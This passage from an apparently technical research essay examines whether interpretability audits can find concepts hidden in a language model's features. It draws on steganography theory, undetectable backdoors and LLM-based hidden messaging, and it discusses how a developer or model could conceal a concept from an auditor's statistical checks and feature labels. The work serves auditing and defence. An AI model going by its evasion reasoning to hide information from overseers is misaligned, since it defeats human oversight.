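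The choice of features matters more. Marks and colleagues were looking for features behind particular behaviours, mainly subject-verb agreement. They compared inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimated how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if a feature took its value from the other input. They kept the features with large effects. Others came from a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies, and many of those responded to gendered pronouns or names. This kind of search is bound to find many features for plural nouns, "he" and "she". A random sample from a dictionary would cover far more topics, so the 82.1% could be much too high for such a sample.

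There is also reason to expect the opposite. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable features of the Pythia model were. Features important for agreement averaged 62 out of 100 and features important to the classifier averaged 82, compared with 53 for random features. A whole dictionary therefore contains more features that are hard to describe, and these may get vague descriptions that would also fit many other features.

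McCann expects collisions to be more common among machine-written descriptions but did not measure them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these descriptions are typically 10 to 20 tokens long. Two descriptions of that length would seldom match word for word even if they meant the same thing, so counting identical strings would not be a good way to measure collisions among them.

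*SAEExplainer* compares meanings instead. For 2,000 features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers took the 10% of pairs with the least similar directions and measured how many were also among the 10% with the most similar descriptions. Descriptions unrelated to the directions would score 10%. The default descriptions on Neuronpedia did worse, at 15.9%, while those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7% and those by the paper's own trained labeller scored 3.7%. Part of the default descriptions' poor result may be an artefact, since the least similar directions by this measure include any that point opposite ways, and opposites can have related meanings. But all three sets of descriptions cover the same features, so the gap between them shows that much of the problem lies in the descriptions.

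### Why detection scores miss collisions

McCann proves that if two features fire on the same test passages and share a description, they must get the same detection-style score, because the score depends only on the passages and the description. Real features rarely match so exactly. The "don't stop" feature, which scored well under the description "stop", is a more realistic case, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate.

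Suppose a scorer applies an overly general description perfectly. It accepts every active passage, but it also accepts the fraction r of inactive passages that fit the description. Its balanced accuracy is

BA = ½[1 + (1 − r)] = 1 − r/2.

If a feature fires only on plural nouns in algebra, the description "plural nouns" would fit most inactive passages, so r might be 0.9 and the score 0.55. This low detection score would show that the description is too broad. A feature that fires only on text about one programming language could be described as "programming". If 2% of inactive passages concern programming, the score is 0.99, and features for dozens of other languages would score about as well with the same description.

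Detection scoring also rewards specificity very little. In the programming example, naming the right language would raise the score by only 0.01, while naming the wrong one would make the scorer reject nearly every active passage and cut the score to about 0.5. This asymmetry is one way that selecting descriptions by detection score could favour generic ones, as McCann predicts.

### Discrimination scoring

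McCann's remedy is to test a description against similar features. For a feature f, researchers first find the features that overlap with it most, measured as the number of passages that activate both divided by the number that activate either. For each such neighbour g, they draw pairs of passages. One passage, t⁺, activates f but not g, and the other, t⁻, activates g but not f. A language model acting as judge reads f's description and estimates the probability J that the feature fires on each passage. The discrimination score is

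S = the share of pairs in which J(t⁺) > J(t⁻), averaged over the neighbours.

A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, however accurate it is. If f fires on one programming language and g on another, "programming" should score about 0.5, and the name of f's language should score close to 1. EleutherAI had already suggested in 2024 that passages activating similar features would make better counterexamples than random text. Paulo and colleagues cite work that found a significant fraction of descriptions could not distinguish highly similar features.

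McCann estimates that discrimination scoring with eight neighbours and four pairs each would cost about 32 times as much as a single detection score. That is right only if a detection score takes one question to the judge. Paulo and colleagues' cost estimate assumes 100 passages per feature, whereas 32 pairs contain 64. At their price per passage, discrimination scoring would cost about $3,800 per million features, less than detection. That price depends on putting five passages in each prompt, and sending them one at a time would raise the cost to roughly $14,000. Either sum is small for a company that trains large models.

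McCann has not yet tried the method, and its main weakness is how it chooses neighbours. A feature for plural nouns in algebra and one for plural nouns in Spanish might never fire on the same passage. Neither would then count as the other's neighbour, so the test would miss that they share a description. McCann mentions the option of choosing neighbours by how similar their descriptions are, which would catch this case. But no way of choosing neighbours helps if the researchers' sample lacks the passages that would separate two features.

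McCann also suggests dividing a feature's detection score by the number of features that share its description, which takes less computation. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. But changing one word of the description would avoid the penalty, and some features rightly share a description because a model may represent the same concept in several layers.

### General descriptions as cover

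A concept can therefore escape notice even if the labeller writes nothing false. Feature 1943 in one dictionary for Gemma-2-9B had the default description "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". *SAEExplainer*'s labeller narrowed this to the programming language Dart and some of its libraries. A test sentence about Dart activated the feature at 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6, while one about an HTML template did not activate it. Searching the default descriptions for "Dart" would have missed this feature, just as a search for the right word would have missed the "Hates" feature.

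An auditor who searched for "programming" would have found it, along with every other feature under that heading. Such collisions make finding a concept slow but not impossible. If 1% of a million features fitted the heading, one person checking each for a minute would need about a month. The auditor also has to know which heading to search, which is harder when nobody expects the concept to be there.

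Longer descriptions can distinguish more features, and some newer methods produce descriptions of several hundred tokens, but the extra words help only if they are true of the feature. *SAEExplainer*'s description of the "Hates" feature, for instance, adds that the film titles have "provocative or humorous themes", which the researchers did not test separately. For the Llama layer above, they had a model write sentences to fit each description and counted how many activated the feature to more than half its recorded maximum. The share was 34% for the default descriptions and 58% for the trained labeller's more specific ones.

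Making descriptions more specific can also make them less broad. In a further test on Gemma-2-9B, the researchers varied how many candidate descriptions they generated for each feature when building the training data, which favoured the candidates that activated the feature most strongly. With ten candidates instead of two, the resulting descriptions were better at producing text that activated the feature, but worse at describing how the feature affected the model's output.

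## When hidden information cannot be detected from statistics

An auditor who can't find a concept by searching descriptions could look for signs of hiding by checking whether the subject's activations are distributed as they should be. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) worked out when such a check must fail for messages.

### The warden's test

Cachin treats the warden's job as a hypothesis test. When a message arrives, the warden must decide whether it is an innocent cover from a distribution P_C, or whether Alice has hidden something in it and it comes from another distribution, P_S. Everyone knows both distributions. The warden can raise a false alarm over an innocent message, with probability α, or miss one with hidden content, with probability β.

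Cachin measures security by the relative entropy,

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x)/P_S(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible messages x. The logarithm is the evidence, in bits, that message x gives in favour of being innocent, and D is the average of this over innocent messages. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A system is ε-secure if D is at most ε.

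Any test boils a message down to a single yes or no, and processing data cannot increase relative entropy. The relative entropy between the warden's verdicts on innocent and hidden messages is therefore at most ε as well:

α log₂ [α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α)/β] ≤ ε.

If the warden must never accuse an innocent sender, α is 0 and the bound simplifies to β ≥ 2^(−ε). With a relative entropy of 0.1 bit, β is at least 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, so any test misses at least 93% of hidden messages. A warden who accuses 5% of innocent senders still misses at least 83%.

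Repetition helps the warden much more, because evidence accumulates across messages. If Alice hides something in every one of n independent messages, the lower bound on the miss rate of a warden who raises no false alarms falls to 2^(−εn). At 0.1 bit per message, that is 50% after ten messages and 0.1% after a hundred. The actual miss rate may be higher, but Cachin uses Stein's lemma to show that for large n the best test improves at about this exponential rate. A sender who hides imperfectly therefore has to hide information at a lower rate as the messages accumulate.

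A small alteration can be easy to detect. In one of Cachin's examples, the covers are random strings of bits with an even number of 1s. Alice encrypts a one-bit message, puts it in the first position and adjusts the last bit so that the number of 1s is odd. This changes exactly one bit, and the warden can't read the message, but a warden who counts the 1s catches her every time, and the relative entropy is infinite. Likewise, a hidden signal could account for almost no variance in a subject's activations and still be obvious to someone who knew exactly what ordinary activations look like.

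### Perfect security

When the relative entropy is zero, hidden and innocent messages have the same distribution, so the warden can do no better than guess without looking at them. A better test or more messages would not help.

In the simplest case, the cover is a string of uniformly random bits. Alice combines her message with a random key of the same length, and the result is also uniformly random. This scheme is perfectly secure by definition, but Cachin points out that no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

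With more ordinary covers, Alice can hide one bit by dividing the possible covers into two groups of equal total probability. The shared key determines which group means 0 and which means 1. She then picks a cover from the group that matches her bit, keeping the usual relative probabilities within that group. To the warden, who doesn't know the key, either group is equally likely, so the overall distribution is unchanged. If the groups are slightly unequal, say 51% and 49%, the relative entropy is at most 0.02²/ln 2, or about 0.0006 bits.

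To do this, the sender must know P_C accurately and use covers that the warden cannot predict. *Principles of Modern Steganography and Steganalysis* gives the digits of π as an example of an unsuitable cover, because a warden can compute them and would notice any change. Cachin also describes a scheme for senders who don't know P_C in advance, but it needs a long series of independent covers from the same source, and its security is only approximate.

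*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states the general condition, which it credits to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. An encoding is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, meaning a joint distribution over messages and covers that preserves the distribution of each. The lowest-entropy coupling transmits the most information. This theorem again assumes that the sender, the receiver and the warden all know P_C.

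That assumption used to be unrealistic for text, because nobody can write down the probability of a human-written letter. But a language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so a sender can hide a message while exactly matching the probability distribution of the model's ordinary output. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes one such method, iMEC, as perfectly secure but slow and prone to some decoding errors. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), a newer method uses nearly 100% of the randomness in the model's output to carry the message.

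If whole messages have exactly the distribution of innocent ones, no discrepancy can remain at any level. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) objects that matching a distribution may give a false sense of perfect protection, because it ignores higher-level discrepancies in the text. This objection is valid when the model's distribution is the wrong reference, for example because Alice has never written like a language model. Cachin had already called the accuracy of the cover model the crucial issue, and *An Epistemological Approach to Steganography* (2009) argues that assuming away this empirical side of the prisoners' problem makes the problem much simpler than it is.

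### Wardens with limited computing time

Cachin's bound holds even for a warden with unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) requires only that hidden messages go undetected by wardens with limited computing time.

They define security by a game. The warden first draws as many ordinary messages from the channel as the time limit allows. The warden then submits texts to a box, which either hides each text in a series of messages or ignores it and returns ordinary messages of the same length. Finally, the warden guesses whether the box is hiding anything. The warden's advantage is

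|Pr(guesses "hiding" when the box hides) − Pr(guesses "hiding" when it doesn't)|,

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a warden who is always right. The system is secure if no warden within the limits on time and queries has an advantage above some small ε.

This definition can give very different results from Cachin's. Suppose the covers are strings of 1,000 random bits, and Alice disguises one particular message using bits that an algorithm generates from a 128-bit key. At most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible strings can then occur, so the relative entropy is infinite. A warden with unlimited time could try every key, but no real warden could, and there is no usable shortcut if the algorithm is good.

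Hopper and colleagues prove that secure steganographic systems exist for any channel in which every block of the message is unpredictable enough that no single outcome has a probability of one half or more. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Hopper and colleagues also show that if a secure steganographic system exists, then one-way functions must exist.

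Alice no longer needs a formula for P_C, but she needs a sampler that draws ordinary messages on demand, given everything sent so far. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of all their constructions, which assume a perfect sampler that makes independent draws and can go back to an earlier point and draw again. A person writing letters may not be able to do this, and they warn that a real warden would exploit this. Backes and Cachin, in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, likewise note that an email conversation between people would be hard to use as cover because nobody can easily restart it from a given point. In their model, the warden can use the sampler too.

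The sender may also need a very large number of samples. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, by Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, considers a sender who knows only how unpredictable the covers are. To hide w bits in each cover, this sender must draw at least c × 2^w samples per cover, where c approaches 0.18 as the system approaches perfect security and reliability. At 20 bits per cover, that is about 190,000 samples. The sender can't avoid this by inventing covers, because a cover that the sampler did not produce might never occur naturally. The warden may know more than the samples reveal, because the paper also allows the warden a description of the channel, since anyone reading Alice's mail has some idea of what a reasonable email looks like.

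### The missing reference for activations

For a labelled network, P_S would be the distribution of the subject's activations, and P_C their distribution if the subject did not carry the concept. Going from messages to activations is an argument by analogy. The nearest published theorems concern other things, mostly network weights.

Unlike letters, activations are completely determined by the weights and the input text, apart from rounding errors. An auditor with the weights can recompute them like the digits of π, so on a given text there is no randomness for a message to replace. In Cachin's model, if outside circumstances that everyone knows about affect the covers, the warden compares the two distributions given those circumstances. Here, that means comparing them given the input text.

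Perfect hiding would be impossible if the auditor had an innocent copy of the subject, identical except that it lacked the concept. The auditor could run both models on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. Any difference would be visible, and if the activations never differed, the subject's would carry no extra information. *Kerckhoffs in Prison* makes the corresponding point about ordinary steganography, where giving the warden the original cover would compromise security.

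Nobody has a copy like that. Training on slightly different data, or on the same data in a different order, produces different weights, and the auditor doesn't know which weights an innocent subject would have had. The randomness that could protect a hidden concept therefore comes from training, and P_C has to be a distribution over the models that honest training might have produced.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trainer has planted in a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable, relative to a particular honest training procedure, if no efficient test can tell backdoored models from models trained by that procedure. In the strongest version of the definition, the test has a complete description of the trained model, including all its weights.

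For some networks this reference distribution is exact. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a trainer can plant a backdoor in a restricted class of networks and leave the weights so close to clean ones that no test does much better than guessing, even with unlimited computing power. But the first layer of these networks is drawn at random from a known distribution and never changed by training. A language model's trained layers have no known distribution to compare with. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, had the same problem with image classifiers. Because pre-trained models "lack a canonical distribution over clean weights", they had to construct a reference distribution before they could prove anything about detection.

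Both results are about weights, not about whether a labeller would describe a concept correctly. But they show that an auditor who has all the weights may still be unable to detect what a trainer has planted.

### What an auditor can use instead

The obvious substitute is the base model, the version before fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). Comparing against it worked for Bersia and Gaintseva's word-hiding copies, but those had trained only on the guessing game, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many things at once.

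Collecting more of the same data won't show the auditor why a feature's activation rate changed. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens in the base model and 1.2% in the fine-tuned model being audited. The relative entropy is only about 0.00026 bits per token, but over a million tokens, treated as independent, it adds up to about 260 bits, so the auditor can be practically certain that the rate has changed. The change might come from a hidden concept, or from a batch of recipes in the fine-tuning data. Another million tokens would only make the auditor more certain of the change. To learn whether it was innocent, the auditor would need to know how the feature behaves in models with innocent fine-tuning.

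*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a model's written output. A developer can train a model to leak secrets from its prompts while its output shifts no more than it would under ordinary fine-tuning. Westphal and colleagues instead look for the secret in the model's activations, and flag the model if the secret is easier to recover from them than from the base model's activations. Their threshold allows for 5% false alarms on the base model itself. The rate could be higher for innocently fine-tuned models, which an auditor would most want to avoid accusing.

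They also prove the theorem closest to the question here. Under certain conditions, a secret that remains recoverable while the activations look benign must depend on a combination of signals. The theorem concerns a secret that the researchers already know and can test for, and it assumes the benign distribution is known. An auditor looking for an unknown concept has neither advantage.

Comparing the subject with an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, can fail in the opposite way. If the subject had already learned the concept by then, both models have it, and the comparison may not reveal it. Using a still earlier checkpoint reduces that risk but adds unrelated differences. At the extreme, the untrained network certainly lacks the concept, along with everything else the subject learned.

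A separately trained model could also supply the reference. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) consider this for written reasoning in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, but note that normal reasoning varies substantially between models, so a reference from one may not suit another. Activations should be even harder to compare, because separately trained networks may use different directions for the same concept.

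Anwar and colleagues also point out that collecting examples of benign reasoning is circular, because researchers would first have to know which examples are steganographic, which is what they are trying to find out. Identifying an innocent subject is circular too, because an auditor who could certify that a model lacked a concept would already have a reliable way to find the concept. Anwar and colleagues therefore do without a reference distribution and compare how much different readers gain from the same signal.

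Comparing descriptions instead of activations doesn't solve the problem either. If the labeller works from the same texts for two models, statistically identical activations will produce statistically identical descriptions. But matching descriptions don't imply matching activations, since two very different features can both be labelled "plural nouns".

### What a hider has to imitate

The lack of a reference also makes hiding harder, because a sender can reach a relative entropy near zero only by matching a particular P_C. A developer trying to conceal a concept from an auditor would have to guess which model the auditor will compare the subject with, and at which layers. If the base model and an earlier checkpoint differ, the subject's activations can't match both. An auditor who keeps the choice of reference secret, or adds a new one later, therefore makes it harder for the developer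 to be sure the concept is well hidden.

Sampling would not help the developer much. The equivalent of Hopper and colleagues' sampler would train a new innocent model for every draw, and with large models even a handful of draws would be very expensive. Under the bound from Dedić and colleagues, a hider with no other knowledge of honest training would need about 190,000 training runs to hide 20 bits in one model. Real developers know far more about their own training, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to them, but it gives an idea of how much a hider depends on knowing the target distribution by some means other than sampling.

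A code may develop unintentionally if a developer rewards agreeable feature descriptions. That training doesn't compare the activations with the distribution they would have if nothing were hidden, so there is no particular reason to expect the code to be statistically undetectable. The labeller could still miss it, because it doesn't make that comparison either.

In that case the developer may be able to make a much better reference than the base model. The developer could train a second copy from the same checkpoint, on the same data in the same order, and leave out only the reward for agreeable descriptions. Small differences can grow during training, so the two copies would not match exactly. Training several pairs with different random seeds would show which differences recur when the reward is present. This comparison would detect only the effects of that reward, so it would miss a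 concept that both copies learned from their shared data.

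## How much information can be hidden

Alice's payload can grow in proportion to the size of the cover if her altered covers exactly match the distribution of innocent covers. If they match only nearly, the payload she can send at a fixed risk of detection grows only with the square root of the cover's size.

### Room under perfect hiding

The limit for perfect hiding is the entropy of the cover, the average number of bits needed to describe it after ideal compression. *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) describes how Alice could reach this limit in theory. She and Bob agree on an ideal compression program, which turns ordinary covers into random-looking bits. Alice encrypts her message so that it looks random too, then runs the program backwards on it to produce a plausible cover. Bob compresses the cover and decrypts the result to recover the message.

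Suppose the cover is 10,000 independent bits, each with a 0.6 probability of being 1. Its entropy is 0.971 bits per element, so Alice could hide up to about 9,710 bits in it, and twice as many in a cover twice as long.

When data is hidden in text from a language model, the number of bits that fit varies from token to token. *Relatively-Secure LLM-Based Steganography via Constrained Markov Decision Processes for High-Efficiency Embedding* (2025) explains that the entropy of the model's distribution for a token sets the number of bits that token can carry on average. A choice among ten equally likely tokens allows 3.3 bits, while a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% allows only 0.08.

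Alice can hide data only in randomness that the warden can't account for. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) reduced the room for hidden data in one model's output to less than 0.5% by rerunning the model and checking its token choices. An auditor can likewise recompute a subject's activations, which leaves only the randomness in how training turned out for hiding data.

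Alice may also be able to draw covers but not describe their distribution. She can then hide w bits in a cover by drawing until one decodes to those bits, which takes about 2^w draws. The lower bound from Dedić and colleagues shows that a sender who can only sample cannot avoid this exponential growth. They also give a method that takes 2^w draws per cover, with a rate within 2.5 bits per cover of the maximum the bound allows.

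Spreading a message over many covers takes far fewer draws than hiding it in one. Hiding 20 bits in a single cover takes about a million draws, but hiding one bit in each of 20 covers takes about 40 in total. The bound doesn't limit what a network can learn, because training adjusts the weights directly instead of drawing finished networks and rejecting most of them.

### The square-root law

Even a small error in Alice's model of the covers limits how much she can safely send. Suppose she believes that the probability of a 1 is 0.59, when it is really 0.6, and generates the whole cover from that model. The relative entropy is then about 0.0003 bits per element. If she accepts a total relative entropy of 0.1 bits, a warden who raises no false alarms will miss at least 93% of hidden messages, but she can send only about 330 elements. To use a longer cover, she has to leave most of it unaltered.

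Filler shows how much she can alter. Let each of n cover elements be 1 with probability p, and let Alice replace a fraction g of them with bits that are 1 with a different probability q. The overall probability of a 1 becomes p + g(q − p). Relative entropy is zero when g is zero and can never be negative, so its graph starts out flat and rises with the square of g:

D ≈ n g² (p − q)² / [2 ln 2 · p(1 − p)].

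If Alice wants to keep D at or below some limit ε, the number of elements she can replace is

ng ≈ √n · √[2 ln 2 · ε · p(1 − p)] / |p − q|.

Everything after √n is constant, so the number of safe replacements grows with the square root of the cover's size.

On average, half of encrypted bits are 1s, so q = 0.5. If each replaced element carries one bit of the message, the formula gives the following payloads for p = 0.6 and ε = 0.1.

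| Cover (bits) | Payload with random replacement (bits) | Share of cover | Limit with perfect hiding (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 182 | 1.8% | 9,710 |
| 40,000 | 365 | 0.9% | 38,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,824 | 0.18% | 971,000 |

Alice can hide twice as much data in a cover four times as long without becoming easier to detect. A warden who counts the 1s in an innocent cover of 10,000 bits expects 6,000, with a standard deviation of 49. Alice's 182 replacements lower the expected count by 18, well within the normal variation. In a cover of 40,000 bits, the standard deviation is 98 and her 365 replacements lower the expected count by about 36, so she is just as hard to detect. But if she kept replacing 1.8% of the bits, as in the first cover, the expected count in a cover of a million bits would fall by about 1,800, or nearly four standard deviations.

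Filler and Ker each prove both directions of the square root law. If the payload grows faster than √n, a warden can eventually detect it with as few errors as desired. If it grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing.

Alice can improve on this slightly by encoding part of the message in her choice of which elements to change. In one scheme Filler describes, she hides three bits in seven pixels by changing at most one of them. With the best possible coding, the safe payload grows as √n · log n, so increasing the number of elements from 10,000 to 40,000 would multiply the payload by about 2.3 instead of 2.

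The simplest proofs of the square root law assume that cover elements are independent. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the law to covers in which each element depends on the one before. Ker conjectured that it also holds for more complicated covers if the dependence between elements fades quickly with distance. The simplest proofs also assume that Alice decides whether to change each element independently of the others, but Ker gives a version in which she picks a fixed number of places at random. All versions assume that her changes disturb the cover's distribution.

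The proofs also assume that the warden fully knows that distribution. Filler adds that this assumption isn't essential, because the law applies whenever the warden can build a detector that is better than guessing.

Ker reports that the law also requires the secret key, which tells Bob where to look, to grow at least in proportion to the payload. With a shorter key there are too few possible hiding places, and a warden can detect payloads that the law would otherwise allow. A network's weights are a very long key by this standard, but the auditor has a copy of them.

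### What happened with real images

Photographs don't satisfy these assumptions exactly, so the law needed testing. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tried three ways of hiding data in images against four detectors, with many sizes of image and payload. The results agreed closely with the law.

Filler reproduces one set of results for JPEG images with roughly 16,000 to 250,000 usable coefficients, the numbers that encode the picture. The researchers looked for the largest payload at which the detector's average error rate stayed at 10%, then did the same for 25%. The payload grew in proportion to the cover size raised to the power of 0.53 at the 10% error rate and 0.54 at the 25% rate, where the square root law predicts 0.5.

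Later experiments with batches of images gave a very different result. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, report that work before their own found an exponent of about 0.85 for batches of up to 16,000 images, so four times as many images allow about 3.2 times the payload. In those experiments, Alice used a trained detector to decide how much to hide in each image, and she hid the most in images where doing so barely changed the detector's output.

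The proofs of the square-root law rule out a substantial supply of such nearly free places. Suppose that the fraction of images whose squared response to a full payload is below x grows as x^b for small x. If Alice fills the k least responsive of n images, the largest squared response among them is of order (k/n)^(1/b), and the total is of order k(k/n)^(1/b). Keeping that total constant gives

k ∝ n^(1/(1 + b)).

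A small b means that many images barely respond, and the exponent is close to 1. Dworetzky and Fridrich estimated b for four detectors. Using those estimates, the formula predicted exponents of 0.68 to 0.75 for this way of spreading the payload, and they measured 0.72 to 0.76.

Those figures assume that Alice and the warden use the same detector. In tests with up to 4,096 images, the exponents usually fell when the detectors differed. The worst case for Alice was an exponent of 0.13, when she relied on a weak detector and the warden used a neural network. Four times as many images then allowed only about 20% more payload. The warden's detector didn't have to be better than hers to reduce the exponent. An image that barely affects one detector may affect another, so these payloads are safe only against the detector in the test, whereas the square-root law applies to the best possible detector.

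### Room in an activation

An activation has far more raw room than a description. Shi and colleagues give a general bound. If each of m entries lies between −R and R, and a reader can tell two values apart only when they differ by at least δ, then the number N of distinguishable activations satisfies

log₂ N ≤ m log₂(1 + 2R/δ).

An activation with unlimited precision could hold unlimited information. A Gemma-2-9b activation has 3,584 entries, so at 16 bits each it has room for 57,344 bits. Even if noise left only 16 distinguishable levels per entry, or 4 bits, it would have room for 14,336 bits.

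A description of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 can carry at most 340 bits, and most strings of that length are nonsense. An activation usually has many active features, so it is fairer to count all their descriptions together. Specifying which 100 of 16,384 features are active takes about 875 bits. A list of descriptions can't convey more than that about which features are active, even if every description is unique. The strengths of the features would add more information, but descriptions don't record them.

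A model can't necessarily use all of an activation's capacity, though. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept a trained language model's weights fixed and adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce a given text from it. Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have 2,048 entries and can hold 32,768 bits, could reproduce texts of up to 512 tokens. The vector supplied about 2,120 bits on average, or 6% of its capacity, and the rest of the information needed to reproduce the text came from the model's ability to predict English text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the longest text was 1,568 tokens and the vector supplied about 4,870 bits.

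Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce only 316 tokens when the text was random words instead of prose, but the vector supplied about as much information as it did for prose. The limit therefore seems to be on the number of bits rather than the length of the text. It also depends on the model that reads the vector. Pythia-1.4B has vectors of the same size but could use only about 790 bits.

These measurements of what a model can read don't show how much a subject could hide. Kuratov and colleagues optimised each vector only for a single text, whereas an activation in the middle of a network also has to carry whatever the model needs for its ordinary work.

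### Storing data and computing with it

A model's weights can also hold hidden data. Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, hid data in the low-order bits of trained weights, the bits that least affect each weight's value. According to *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025), ten kinds of model could hold 19 to 27 hidden bits in every 32-bit weight without losing performance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, also found a large capacity in three networks, including a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Accuracy fell rapidly once they overwrote more than a certain number of bits.

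Much of this capacity existed because the weights were more precise than they needed to be, and rounding them removes it. It is also of little use to the model, because the researchers could overwrite those bits only because they had almost no effect on its behaviour. Someone with the weights file could recover a document hidden in those bits, but the model couldn't use that document as a concept in its reasoning.

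To use a concept, a model has to compute it from the input and combine it with other features. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, argues that models are very likely to run short of computing capacity, even when they have plenty of room to store features. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing with features can take far more neurons than storing them. If only a few features are active at once, storing m of them can take as few as on the order of log m neurons.

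For computation, Adler and Shavit consider networks with m outputs, each of which should be on when two particular inputs are both on. The same outputs can come in m! different orders, and a network needs different parameters for each order, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which grows as m log m. If the network has a fixed number of layers, each with n × n weights of fixed precision, m can be at most of order n²/log n. For n = 3,584 that is about a million, ignoring constant factors that the theorem leaves open. They also construct networks that come close to this bound.

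The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a large family. Shi and colleagues point out that a single specialised function may need far fewer resources. So the theorem can't show that a subject has no capacity left for one particular hidden concept. It does suggest that a large hidden system of concepts would compete with the visible ones for parameters.

A hidden concept that is rarely active may need almost no extra width in a model's activations. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate how wide an activation must be for a single layer to work out, for every pair among m stored features, whether both are on. The features have random directions, and k of them are active at a time. When k is small enough, the width needed is between 2 and 16 times k log m, depending on how the layer sets its thresholds and which errors count.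 Going from one million features to two million raises log m by 5%, while doubling k doubles the width. Each output still needs its own unit to read it.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues designed networks of width d that can imitate logical circuits of width about d^1.5. Training may not find the same solutions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a small network of 50 neurons to compute 100 features. When training minimised the squared error, the network learned half the features perfectly and ignored the others. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve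 features. Training can therefore produce a network whose features share neurons, but whether it does may depend on the objective.

Finding a concept in an activation doesn't prove that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues in which suitable random, untrained networks let a reader work out whether any two inputs were both on.

### How repeated use adds up

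In work on batches, Ker also analyses a warden who pools weak evidence from many covers, and an auditor can pool evidence from many tokens in the same way. Suppose a subject uses a hidden concept on a fraction u of tokens, always in the same code, and the auditor doesn't know which tokens. By the reasoning behind the square-root law, the relative entropy after T tokens is roughly proportional to Tu², so a concept used a tenth as often takes about a hundred times as much text to detect.

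Suppose a feature is normally active on 1% of tokens, but on half of the tokens where the subject uses the hidden concept. Each token then contributes about 17.5u² bits of evidence. The table shows how much text it takes to accumulate 10 bits. With that much evidence, a warden who raises no false alarms could miss as few as 0.1% of cases.

| How often the subject uses the concept | Tokens needed | Uses in that text |
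|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 1,000 | 570,000 | 570 |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 57 million | 5,700 |
| 1 token in 100,000 | 5.7 billion | 57,000 |

Paulo and colleagues ran their subject on 10 million tokens, which would be more than enough in the first case and too few in the other two. An auditor with a good guess about where the concept matters would need far fewer. If the subject used the concept on 10% of the tokens in a well-chosen set of texts, about 210 tokens would provide the same 10 bits.

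Applying the law to tokens is an analogy, because the proofs cover independent elements and simple chains, and the experiments used images. Tokens in a passage depend on one another in more complicated ways, so a million of them may provide much less evidence than a million independent ones. The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows the feature's normal rate is 1%, but there is usually no reliable reference for that rate.

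Even without the square-root law, additional tokens never leave an auditor worse off if the auditor has a correct reference and makes the best use of them, because they can never reduce the relative entropy. But they may add very little, since a subject might use a concept mainly in places where a particular test barely responds, just as some images hardly affected Alice's detector. The results with mismatched detectors suggest that an auditor should use several tests that work in different ways, though nobody ran those experiments on features.

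The usual labelling pipeline doesn't pool evidence. The labeller receives 40 passages for each feature, whether researchers run the subject model on ten million tokens or ten billion. A longer run can turn up better passages, but they still won't show that a feature has been active slightly too often.

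## Information that is present but that the labeller cannot use

Extra passages help an auditor only if somebody can interpret them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Shannon's mutual information between the messages and the opponent's plans is high, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. An analyst with neither the key nor that much computing power learns almost nothing from them.

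For the same reason, mutual information is the wrong measure of what a labeller can find. The subject's weights and an activation together determine everything the later layers will do with that activation, so an auditor who has both has all the information, but may still be unable to extract a hidden concept from it.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues measure information relative to a set V of prediction methods that a reader can actually carry out. Each method f takes some evidence x and gives a probability for every possible value y of the thing to be predicted. The uncertainty that remains under the best method in V is

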